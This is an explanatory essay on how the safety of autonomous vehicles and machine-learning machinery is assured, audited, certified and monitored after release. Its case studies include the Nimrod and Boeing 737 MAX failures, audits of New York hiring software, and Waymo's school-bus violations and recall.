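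It is also unclear where the 95% would come from. Engineers can calculate it for a braking distance from repeated stops, but for a claim such as "the hazard list is complete" it is somebody's opinion. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA study, found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a comparison with past cases. A single figure for the whole case therefore deserves little trust, though the arithmetic is still useful for finding the claims the case depends on most.

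### Nimrod and the search for support

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Hawkins recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". It was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

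Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, blames the method itself. People who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, even if it isn't, and that certifiers should not rely on one. Her testimony to the US Senate, which appears in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments and spend little time making the system safer.

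This could happen at the delivery company. An engineer whose job is to show that the vehicles stop for hidden pedestrians will collect successful stops, while nobody is assigned to collect passes at 38 km/h.

Leveson says the Nimrod investigation put the main responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave's own conclusion, which was that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He judged that document severely, but his conclusion also implies that a good safety case would have saved the aircraft.

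Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the criticism about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, call it credible, but they reject the idea that engineers only ever write the case after development is over. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

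One way to test a safety case is to have its authors challenge it as they write. In Hawkins' method, they stop after each layer of the argument, look for serious challenges and deal with them before going further. They also record each challenge and its answer so that later readers can see what they considered. This should catch problems while the design is still easy to change. But the authors want the vehicle approved, so they will probably find it easier to spot challenges they can answer than ones they can't.

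For that reason Hawkins also requires review by people who did not write the case. Wilkinson goes further, arguing that rigorous challenge by the regulator is what protects the British and Australian offshore regimes from confirmation bias, and that Leveson pays this too little attention. Such challenge works only where the regulator has enough skilled staff. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on regulatory culture among the standard criticisms of safety cases.

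### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case can also become false after it has been approved. The delivery company updates its software every six weeks, and for each update it would have to work out which claims the evidence still supports. Retraining the detector, for example, would invalidate the evidence from the 3,000 encounters but not from the 50 braking tests.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose automating part of this work. Each claim in the GSN diagram would carry a label linking it to its evidence and to a monitor on the running system. If a van passed a parked lorry at 38 km/h, the monitor would reopen the speed claim. After an update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which needed a new proof, a simulation or a human review. So far the researchers have built only the part that redraws the argument when the results of a mathematical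 check change. The rest, which is still a design, also includes monitors that reopen a claim when a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. All the doubts about such scores would apply to those monitors too.

Hawkins suggests restricting or even halting operations while engineers work out what a new fact means, because updating the document doesn't protect anyone during that time. For example, the fleet could be limited to 20 km/h beside all parked vehicles until the maker knows why one of the fleet's vehicles failed to slow down.

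### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson says there is almost no evidence that they are effective. She has also written that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim.

Wilkinson's best evidence in response is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. It found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These are mostly the views of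 people who worked within the regime, which Wilkinson helped to develop.

Better evidence would be hard to get because major disasters are rare and British offshore safety changed in many ways at once after Piper Alpha. Minor injuries are more common but, as Wilkinson points out, their numbers do not track the risk of a major accident. Habli and colleagues are right that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost, but this is a weak defence of safety cases.

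There is even less evidence for autonomous systems. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, checked its assurance objectives for such systems against other guidance and applied them in several projects, but still judged that they were much better grounded in theory than in practice and not yet "proven through use". Researchers could at least test the review step without waiting for accidents, by planting known defects in a set of safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. For example, they could put braking tests from a dry track in a case that covers rain.

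## Audits, certification and the independence of the assessor

The maker of the delivery fleet can hire an outside assessor to check its safety case or its working practices, and the law sometimes requires this. The value of the assessor's approval depends on what they examined and who they answer to.

In a process audit, the auditor checks how a company works. For the delivery fleet, they might check whether an engineer from outside the project has to approve each software update, and whether this happened for the last ten. In a product assessment, the assessor checks the product itself, for example by testing whether a van with the current software stops in time for a dummy. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a process or a product meets a particular standard. A company can therefore hold a certificate for its processes even if no outsider has tested its vehicles.

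A process audit stays relevant for longer than a test of one van, because the company may approve updates in the same way for years but will replace the tested software within six weeks.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the maker hires a firm to audit how it releases software and to assess its claim that the vans stop for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The maker and the firm first agree on the scope, which is the depots, software version, streets and weather that the work covers. The client usually proposes the scope. If it leaves out the remote operators, the firm will not notice that their permissions arrive four seconds late.

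Next they agree on the criteria the firm will compare the evidence with. "Every release has a record showing that the old tests passed" is a usable criterion, unlike "The company has a strong safety culture", because two auditors would probably reach the same answer on it.

The firm then reads the procedures, the safety case and the test records. Whether it gets the raw records or only summaries matters a great deal, because a summary of the 50 emergency stops might give the average stopping distance without mentioning that the track was dry. Interviews help show whether people do what the documents describe. A manager may explain the release procedure correctly, but an engineer may admit that the team skips half of it before a deadline.

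Nobody has time to check everything, so auditors take samples. If a safety case contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them badly supported, and the firm checks 50 at random, the chance that it picks none of the 20 is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 35%.

If 20 of 1,000 claims are badly supported, an auditor would have to check about 140 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one claim is badly supported, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on the claims that matter most or look weakest, as long as the auditors, not the client, choose which claims to check.

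The same applies to tests the firm watches. If the maker's engineers choose where the dummy stands and have rehearsed the run, a successful stop is weak evidence. The assessor learns more by moving the dummy at the last minute or asking for a wet track.

Auditors commonly grade their findings by seriousness. Suppose an auditor finds that two of 12 release records contain no test results because someone released the software without running the tests. Running the tests now would complete the records but wouldn't stop it happening again, so the company has to find and remove the cause, perhaps by changing the release tool to reject any version without results. The certification firm checks the change before it issues the certificate. For management systems, auditors normally return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years.

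The certificate lists the company, the sites, the standard and its edition, the scope and the dates. A reader can conclude that the company corrected any serious departures from the standard that the firm found in what it examined. The certificate does not give a collision rate. It also usually omits the sample size and the problems the company fixed before certification, which an outsider might find more informative than the result.

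### Independence and who checks the assessor

Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, calls a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. ISO 26262 requires less. At its lowest levels of independence, the reviewer only has to be someone other than the work's author, and at its highest, the reviewer must come from outside the author's department. A reviewer could meet the highest level and still hold share options that become worthless if the release is late.

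As Koopman describes UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, reviewers must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their competence. They must not have worked on the development, and must report to different managers from the developers. For life-critical systems, an external organisation must also accredit their independence. A consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment cannot also carry it out independently.

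Koopman also asks what a company does when the assessor's opinion is negative. The company might hold back the release, or it might have taken the opinion by telephone so that no record exists. If managers need a positive assessment before any release, the pressure to meet a deadline becomes pressure to pass the assessment. That is an improvement, though it also gives managers a reason to look for a lenient assessor.

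| Assessor | Who chooses and pays | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Internal assessor | The maker | The maker's management |
| Paid auditor | The maker | An accreditation body, if the auditor is accredited |
| Technical service, which tests vehicles for an authority | The authority designates it, and the maker usually pays | The type-approval authority |
| Notified body | The maker, from those a state has designated | The state that designated it |
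| Accreditation body | The state appoints it, and assessors pay fees | Accreditation bodies from other countries |
| Public authority | The state | Ministers, legislators and courts |

Accreditation is official confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial for a particular kind of work. The accreditor reads some of the assessor's files and watches some of its audits, but doesn't repeat the audits itself. An accredited firm can therefore produce a weak assessment without the accreditor noticing, especially in a field as new as machine learning, where the accreditor may also be short of experts.

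### A learned safety function under the Machinery Regulation

Suppose the maker of the robot arm at the delivery depot replaces the scanner that stops the arm with a camera and a learned model that recognises people. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery product for which the law requires third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and another is machinery with such a system built in.

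The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the criteria for putting a category of products on this list. The products must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods. Both of these conditions fit a learned camera model well. For other high-risk machinery, such as presses, the maker can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

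Under this wording, a maker could argue that a model trained once and then frozen is not "self-evolving", because it no longer learns after sale. If the argument succeeded, the maker could assess its own camera, even though a frozen model can still fail to recognise a person.

If the category applies, the maker can choose from three procedures:

- **Type examination.** The notified body examines the technical file and a specimen of the system. The maker then has to ensure that every unit matches the specimen.
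- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves and audits the maker's system for design, production and testing.
- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines each unit separately, which suits a one-off installation.

The second of these is mainly a process audit, so even a compulsory outside assessment need not include an outsider testing every new model.

The notified body also doesn't assess the whole arm. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), it assesses only the embedded learned system. The difficulty is that a person's safety depends on the camera and the arm together. If the camera takes 0.2 seconds to recognise someone and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, the minimum distance is

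1.6 × 0.7 + 1.2 ≈ 2.3 m.

A notified body could confirm the camera's figure of 0.2 seconds and issue a valid certificate, but the maker would still be responsible for the brakes and the installer for the distance.

A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years after the notified body issues it, and a maker can use it only from 20 January 2027. A certificate issued in July 2026 would therefore be usable for about four and a half years. If the maker retrained the model as often as the vans' software changes, it would produce about 43 versions in five years. The maker has to tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity, so it matters a great deal who decides which changes those are.

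A state designates a notified body after checking that it meets the regulation's requirements. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification*, the state then informs the Commission and the other member states through the NANDO database. The European Commission notes that the database lists the tasks for which each body is designated. These tasks matter more than the total number of machinery bodies, because a body designated for vehicle lifts can't certify a camera that uses machine learning. States add and remove bodies, so a maker has to check NANDO for the number designated for learned safety functions before choosing its procedure.

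States have had time to prepare because the rules on notified bodies have applied since 20 January 2024, according to EU-OSHA, three years before the rest of the regulation. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reported that one large testing company was designated in April 2025. But designation doesn't guarantee that there are enough specialists. Taylor's *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation* (2025) reported that the association of notified bodies for medical devices, which will also assess AI in those devices, had warned of a shortage that could hinder the AI Act. The association's members would benefit from simpler designation rules, but the warning may still be right.

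The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act partly addressed this by letting a body use a single application for designation under both the Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. The rules for machinery are less settled. The co-ordination group's guidance allows machinery bodies to check learned systems against the AI Act without full designation under it, if they meet some of the Act's rules on independence and competence. The group wrote that guidance before the amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements, so it will probably have to revise this part.

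Assessors also have a large say in the guidance. Staff of notified bodies chair the committee that writes it, and a group of machinery experts then endorses most of it. The staff's role is sensible because they know the work, but they also compete for the clients the guidance affects.

### What driverless-vehicle companies have published

No American law requires a robotaxi company to have its safety case audited, but several companies have paid for audits and announced the results. Most hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo announced three TÜV SÜD reviews (Waymo, 2024; Waymo, 2025), and Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, announced another. Edge Case, an American safety consultancy, reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026.

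| Company | Auditor | What the auditor examined | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | TÜV SÜD | Programme for working with the emergency services | Industry best practice |
| Waymo, 2025 | TÜV SÜD | Processes for managing and assessing the safety case | Industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, on assurance cases |
| Waymo, 2025 | TÜV SÜD | Remote assistance programme | Industry best practice |
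| Aurora, 2024 | TÜV SÜD | Safety management system | Industry best practice |
| Aurora, 2026 | Edge Case | Structure of the safety case and a sample of its claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, NHTSA's safety elements and industry best practice |

The auditors did a fair amount of work. For Waymo's safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read the policies on how staff create claims and find evidence, then interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. It also spent several days at a site watching the remote assistance staff. At Aurora, TÜV SÜD interviewed people up to the chief executive. Edge Case had broad access, worked for three months and chose for itself which claims to examine.

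However, most of these were process audits. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo manages its safety case in line with the chosen documents, which is different from confirming that the claims in it are true. Edge Case came closer to assessing the claims themselves, concluding that Aurora's safety case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Its press release describes the review as "emphasizing the Aurora Driver's maturity and readiness for America's highways", which goes further than those conclusions.

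The best practice documents come from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Waymo's head of safety best practices said the company had spent years informing such practices, so it helped shape the criteria its auditor used. Companies can properly contribute because they know most about the subject, but the resulting criteria may omit whatever the industry finds inconvenient. Remote assistance is an example. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays between vehicle and remote staff ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help the vehicles.

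A case from Austin, Texas, shows why the public might want that figure. In January 2026, two months after Waymo announced the audit of its remote assistance, one of its vehicles stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. One wrong answer doesn't show that the audit was poor, since trained people make mistakes even in well-run programmes. To judge the programme, an outsider would need to know how many questions the agents answer and how many they get wrong, and Waymo's announcement gives neither number.

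The 2024 review raises a similar problem. TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests, which checked, among other things, whether Waymo's vehicles recognised officers' instructions. Nearly two years later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet, partly because some vehicles had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software had changed many times by then, so both findings can be correct.

Neither company's announcements list any shortcomings that the auditors found. There may have been none, but experienced auditors usually find something to correct, and a reader can't tell a clean audit from a shallow one. Gatik, another developer of driverless lorries, announced its results in the same way. Automated Warehouse's *Gatik autonomous trucks get safety validation from TUV SUD* reports that TÜV SÜD validated two phases of the company's safety framework.

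Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its safety framework in August 2026. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Critics can now examine Zoox's reasoning, but no outsider has vouched for the evidence. Waymo's audits, by contrast, let an outsider see the evidence but gave the public only the conclusion.

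Edge Case disclosed in its announcement that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. It said that he takes no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence reports. (Koopman himself co-founded Edge Case.) The disclosure is to the firm's credit, and UL 4600 calls for it. But the people who judged Aurora's safety case work for a company that Aurora's chief executive helps to govern, so they could be scrupulously fair and still not meet Koopman's definition.

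### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, but it left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. In earlier decades the FAA had appointed such people individually. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them, so their pay and promotion depended on the company whose work they were approving.

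*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

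The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements without knowing that Boeing had extended the system to operate at low speeds. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

There is a reasonable case for delegation, since regulators could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and commercial flying became extremely safe while they delegated much of the work. The committee's evidence counts more against how this delegation worked than against delegation itself. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee authorised to act for it, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. But in 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and furlough rankings.

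Under a comparable arrangement for the delivery fleet, an authority would let the maker's engineers approve their own software updates. An authority short of staff would be tempted to do this, since a new version comes out every six weeks.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses bias rather than physical safety, but it is one of the few laws that have required outside audits of automated systems for long enough to produce results. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the applicants.

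The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does so. An employer whose audit looks bad has a reason to decide that its software isn't covered. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking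 the law from one the law doesn't cover.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) examined the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

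The auditors employers hired may have calculated every ratio correctly, but the law achieved little because employers decided whether it applied to them and almost nobody checked.

### Four conditions for a useful audit

An audit needs clear criteria, including what result counts as a failure. New York's law doesn't define a failing result. The auditor needs access to the raw evidence and the people who produced it, and enough competence to recognise what is missing from that evidence. The auditor must also not depend on the client for their next contract or salary. An audit can meet three of these conditions and still be worth little, for example if an expert with full access keeps quiet to protect their job.

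*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, makes the most ambitious proposal, the Independent Audit of AI Systems. Developers would assess risks before release, keep an audit trail of what the system does, and follow local rules. Independent auditors would check all this against rules that allow only a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. The paper cites financial auditing as a precedent, where accounting rules made mandatory in the 1970s led people to trust company accounts.

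Yes-or-no rules would make the criteria clearer, and they suit questions such as whether a van records its speed. They are less suited to assessing a list of hazards, because no rule can specify which hazards are missing. The proposal is strongest on access to data. It calls for recorders like those in aircraft and a public collection of anonymised data on accidents and near misses, which would let outsiders check some of an auditor's conclusions.

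Falco and colleagues leave much about auditors' competence and independence to be settled later. They suggest that professional societies or governments could one day license auditors and fine or bar those who act unethically. They acknowledge that auditors who misrepresent a system's safety are not yet legally liable and risk mainly their reputations. Under their proposal, the audited company could still choose and pay the auditor.

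Financial auditing is a less reassuring model for the independence of AI auditors than it seems if the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron is treated as an exception due to fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other services, much of it consulting. In response, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Any system for AI modelled on financial auditing would probably need both the inspections and the ban.

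Falco and colleagues would rely on insurers, courts and government agencies to make companies accept audits. Insurers have a reason to want strict audits, because they lose money if an auditor is too lenient, but they could also charge more and leave the risk as it is. A regulator that controls permits can act more directly. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would have the regulator ask whether the applicant's vehicles have passed a safety case audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors". A failed audit would then have consequences, but the regulator would still have to decide who qualifies as independent.

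The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories then reduced their pollution.

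An authority could do much the same for driverless vehicles. The maker would pay into a fund, the authority would assign an accredited firm, and a second firm would repeat a few of the checks. Repeating checks would work well for braking tests and speed logs, which the second firm can measure again, but less well for the judgement that a hazard list is complete, because two competent assessors may honestly disagree.

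## Tracking safety after release: incident reports, updates and recalls

An assessor might study the delivery fleet for three months, but the vehicles then drive for years and get new software every six weeks. The maker therefore has to keep checking whether its safety case is still true, which is called in-service monitoring. In each cycle, the vehicles record what they do, and the maker picks out the events that matter, investigates them, corrects the cause, checks that the correction worked and revises the safety case. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed clearer wording on how these steps connect under the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Change to the explanation on reportable occurrences* (2026).

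### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that tests a claim in the safety case. The number of parcels delivered per day is not one, because no safety claim depends on it.

Suppose the maker claims in its safety case that its vehicles brake late no more than once per 100,000 km. At 5 million km a year, that allows an average of about 4.2 late stops a month. The maker sets an action threshold of ten late stops in a month. At the claimed rate, the count will reach ten by chance in about 1% of months, or roughly once in eight years. It will reach ten in about a third of months if the rate has doubled and in about 80% if the rate has tripled. A lower threshold would catch a doubling sooner but cause more false alarms.

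The maker also has to decide beforehand what it will do if the count of late stops reaches ten. It might limit every vehicle to 20 km/h beside parked vans that same day and have engineers review every recording. Without such a rule, a manager facing a deadline could dismiss the tenth late stop as unusual and take no action.

Suppose the fleet has 11 late stops in May. The maker's engineers find from the recordings that eight of them happened in low sun, all with the latest software. The maker goes back to the previous version while the engineers retrain the detector, then releases the corrected version. If the rate were still triple, the fleet would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer late stops in the next month, so a count of four would be good evidence that the correction worked. The engineers then replace the evidence about the old detector in the safety case and add low sun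 to the conditions they test.

Some claims need a threshold of one, such as the claim that the vehicles never pass parked vans at more than 30 km/h.

An indicator can also undercount, because it includes only the events that were detected. A vehicle that never detected a pedestrian, for example, will not log a late stop for that person. The maker should therefore check random samples of ordinary driving and make it easy for the public to report what they saw.

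### Data recorders and who can read them

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which keeps speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. A recorder for automated driving keeps a longer log of when the system was driving and what it did, such as starting an emergency manoeuvre. Neither usually stores all the camera images an investigator would need to work out why a vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian, though the maker may have kept those images in its own files.

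National law largely determines who may read the recorders that the UN rules require. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs the owner's or lessee's consent or a court order, although federal safety investigators have access. The law protects motorists from having their cars' data used against them, but it gives much less help to a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because the robotaxi's owner is usually the company that operates it.

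NHTSA can demand far more than the recorder holds. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about school buses, it asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, the exact software version, any video of remote staff working on the incident, and a reconstruction of the vehicle's planned path. Refusing such a request can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

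### The UN scheme and the American order

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or shortly afterward. UN Regulation 185 is broader.

| | UN Regulation 185 | US Standing General Order |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Safety-relevant occurrences, graded by seriousness | Crashes |
| When | Promptly for critical occurrences, then in short-term and periodic reports | Within five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones |
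| Who receives the reports | Authorities | NHTSA, which publishes much of the data |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet in force | In force, in a version amended in June 2025 |

The 2025 amendment made the American order less demanding. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone died, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or an airbag deployed. They no longer have to report a lesser crash unless the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. When NHTSA (2026) sought approval in March to keep collecting the reports for three more years, it said the changes reduced burdens and sharpened the focus on safety-critical information.

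The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a company can still report sooner. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The company reported minor injuries. It said the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

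A more serious limitation is that the order covers only crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus while children are crossing but doesn't hit them, the order does not require a report. The UN scheme could cover such an event, depending on the threshold authorities set. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes reporting templates and threshold definitions for critical occurrences, but it explains the rules without adding obligations.

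### Why the reports are hard to compare

Suppose two American fleets drive equally well and each has 40 minor scrapes a year. The first detects all 40, repairs them in its own workshop for $800 each and reports none. The second detects only 20, pays a garage $1,300 for each repair and reports all 20. The second fleet looks more dangerous, although both have the same number of scrapes.

The 2025 threshold also means that report counts from before and after it can't be compared directly. A company's reports could fall from 50 in one half-year to 30 in the next just because 20 of its crashes caused less than $1,000 of damage. Most companies also don't publish their mileage, so readers can't tell whether a fleet with many crashes is less safe or drives more.

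Detection by outsiders is just as uneven. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Its drivers had not reported any Waymo vehicles passing them, and the district discovered the violations only when it reviewed the video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A city without bus cameras could have had as many violations without recording any of them.

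### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to load or unload children. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its vehicles' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The vehicles already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. In some encounters, the new predictions wrongly indicated that the Waymo vehicle was in the bus's way, so the vehicle moved off while the stop arm was still out.

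On 22 September, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gave the number of vehicles as about 2,000. Because they were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought other incidents had probably occurred.

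Waymo had also found an incident from 22 September through its monitoring. In October, its engineers identified the cause while studying why such passes had become more frequent. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the fix reached the vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

In a letter on 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district that the software updates were in place. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district counted five more violations after that letter. Some of the vehicles involved may not yet have received the updates. On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

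Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo vehicles. Two or three more violations occurred after the test. Even if the vehicles had approached the buses 100 times without a mistake, the result would have excluded only failure rates above 3%, by the 3/n rule. A 1% failure rate would still mean an average of one violation per hundred buses.

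By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that a local broadcaster had found 22 on video, with children visible in seven.

The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, the remote worker's wrong answer about the bus's signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus at that stop, four of them before the worker answered. This account is preliminary, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. They also know of a bus on a special-needs route that was passed two days later.

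On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. The query could lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

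Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark, but crash rates can miss this hazard because a vehicle can pass many stopped buses illegally before it hits a child.

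### Are human drivers worse?

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Human drivers commit most of the violations in Austin, where the school district records a little over 7,000 a year.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman disputes Waymo's claim. He divides 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymo vehicles in Austin to get 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. Waymo's 2,000 vehicles drive two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, while an average American car covers about 220. Adjusting for distance reduces Waymo's rate from twelve times the human rate to between two and three times. This estimate is rough because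 the figures cover different periods.

The right comparison would be violations per stopped bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but without a published figure, outsiders can't test the company's claim.

Koopman's point about repetition is stronger. He quotes a district police official who said about 98% of drivers cited for passing a bus did not get a second citation that semester. A ticket gives one person a reason to drive differently, but robotaxis share software, so all of them can repeat a mistake until the company corrects it.

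### What a software recall can fix

In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, and many never do. Waymo updated every affected vehicle in 12 days, before it filed the recall. The filing still put the cause and the dates on public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to examine. A completion rate of 100% shows that every vehicle received the update, but it doesn't show whether the update fixed the problem.

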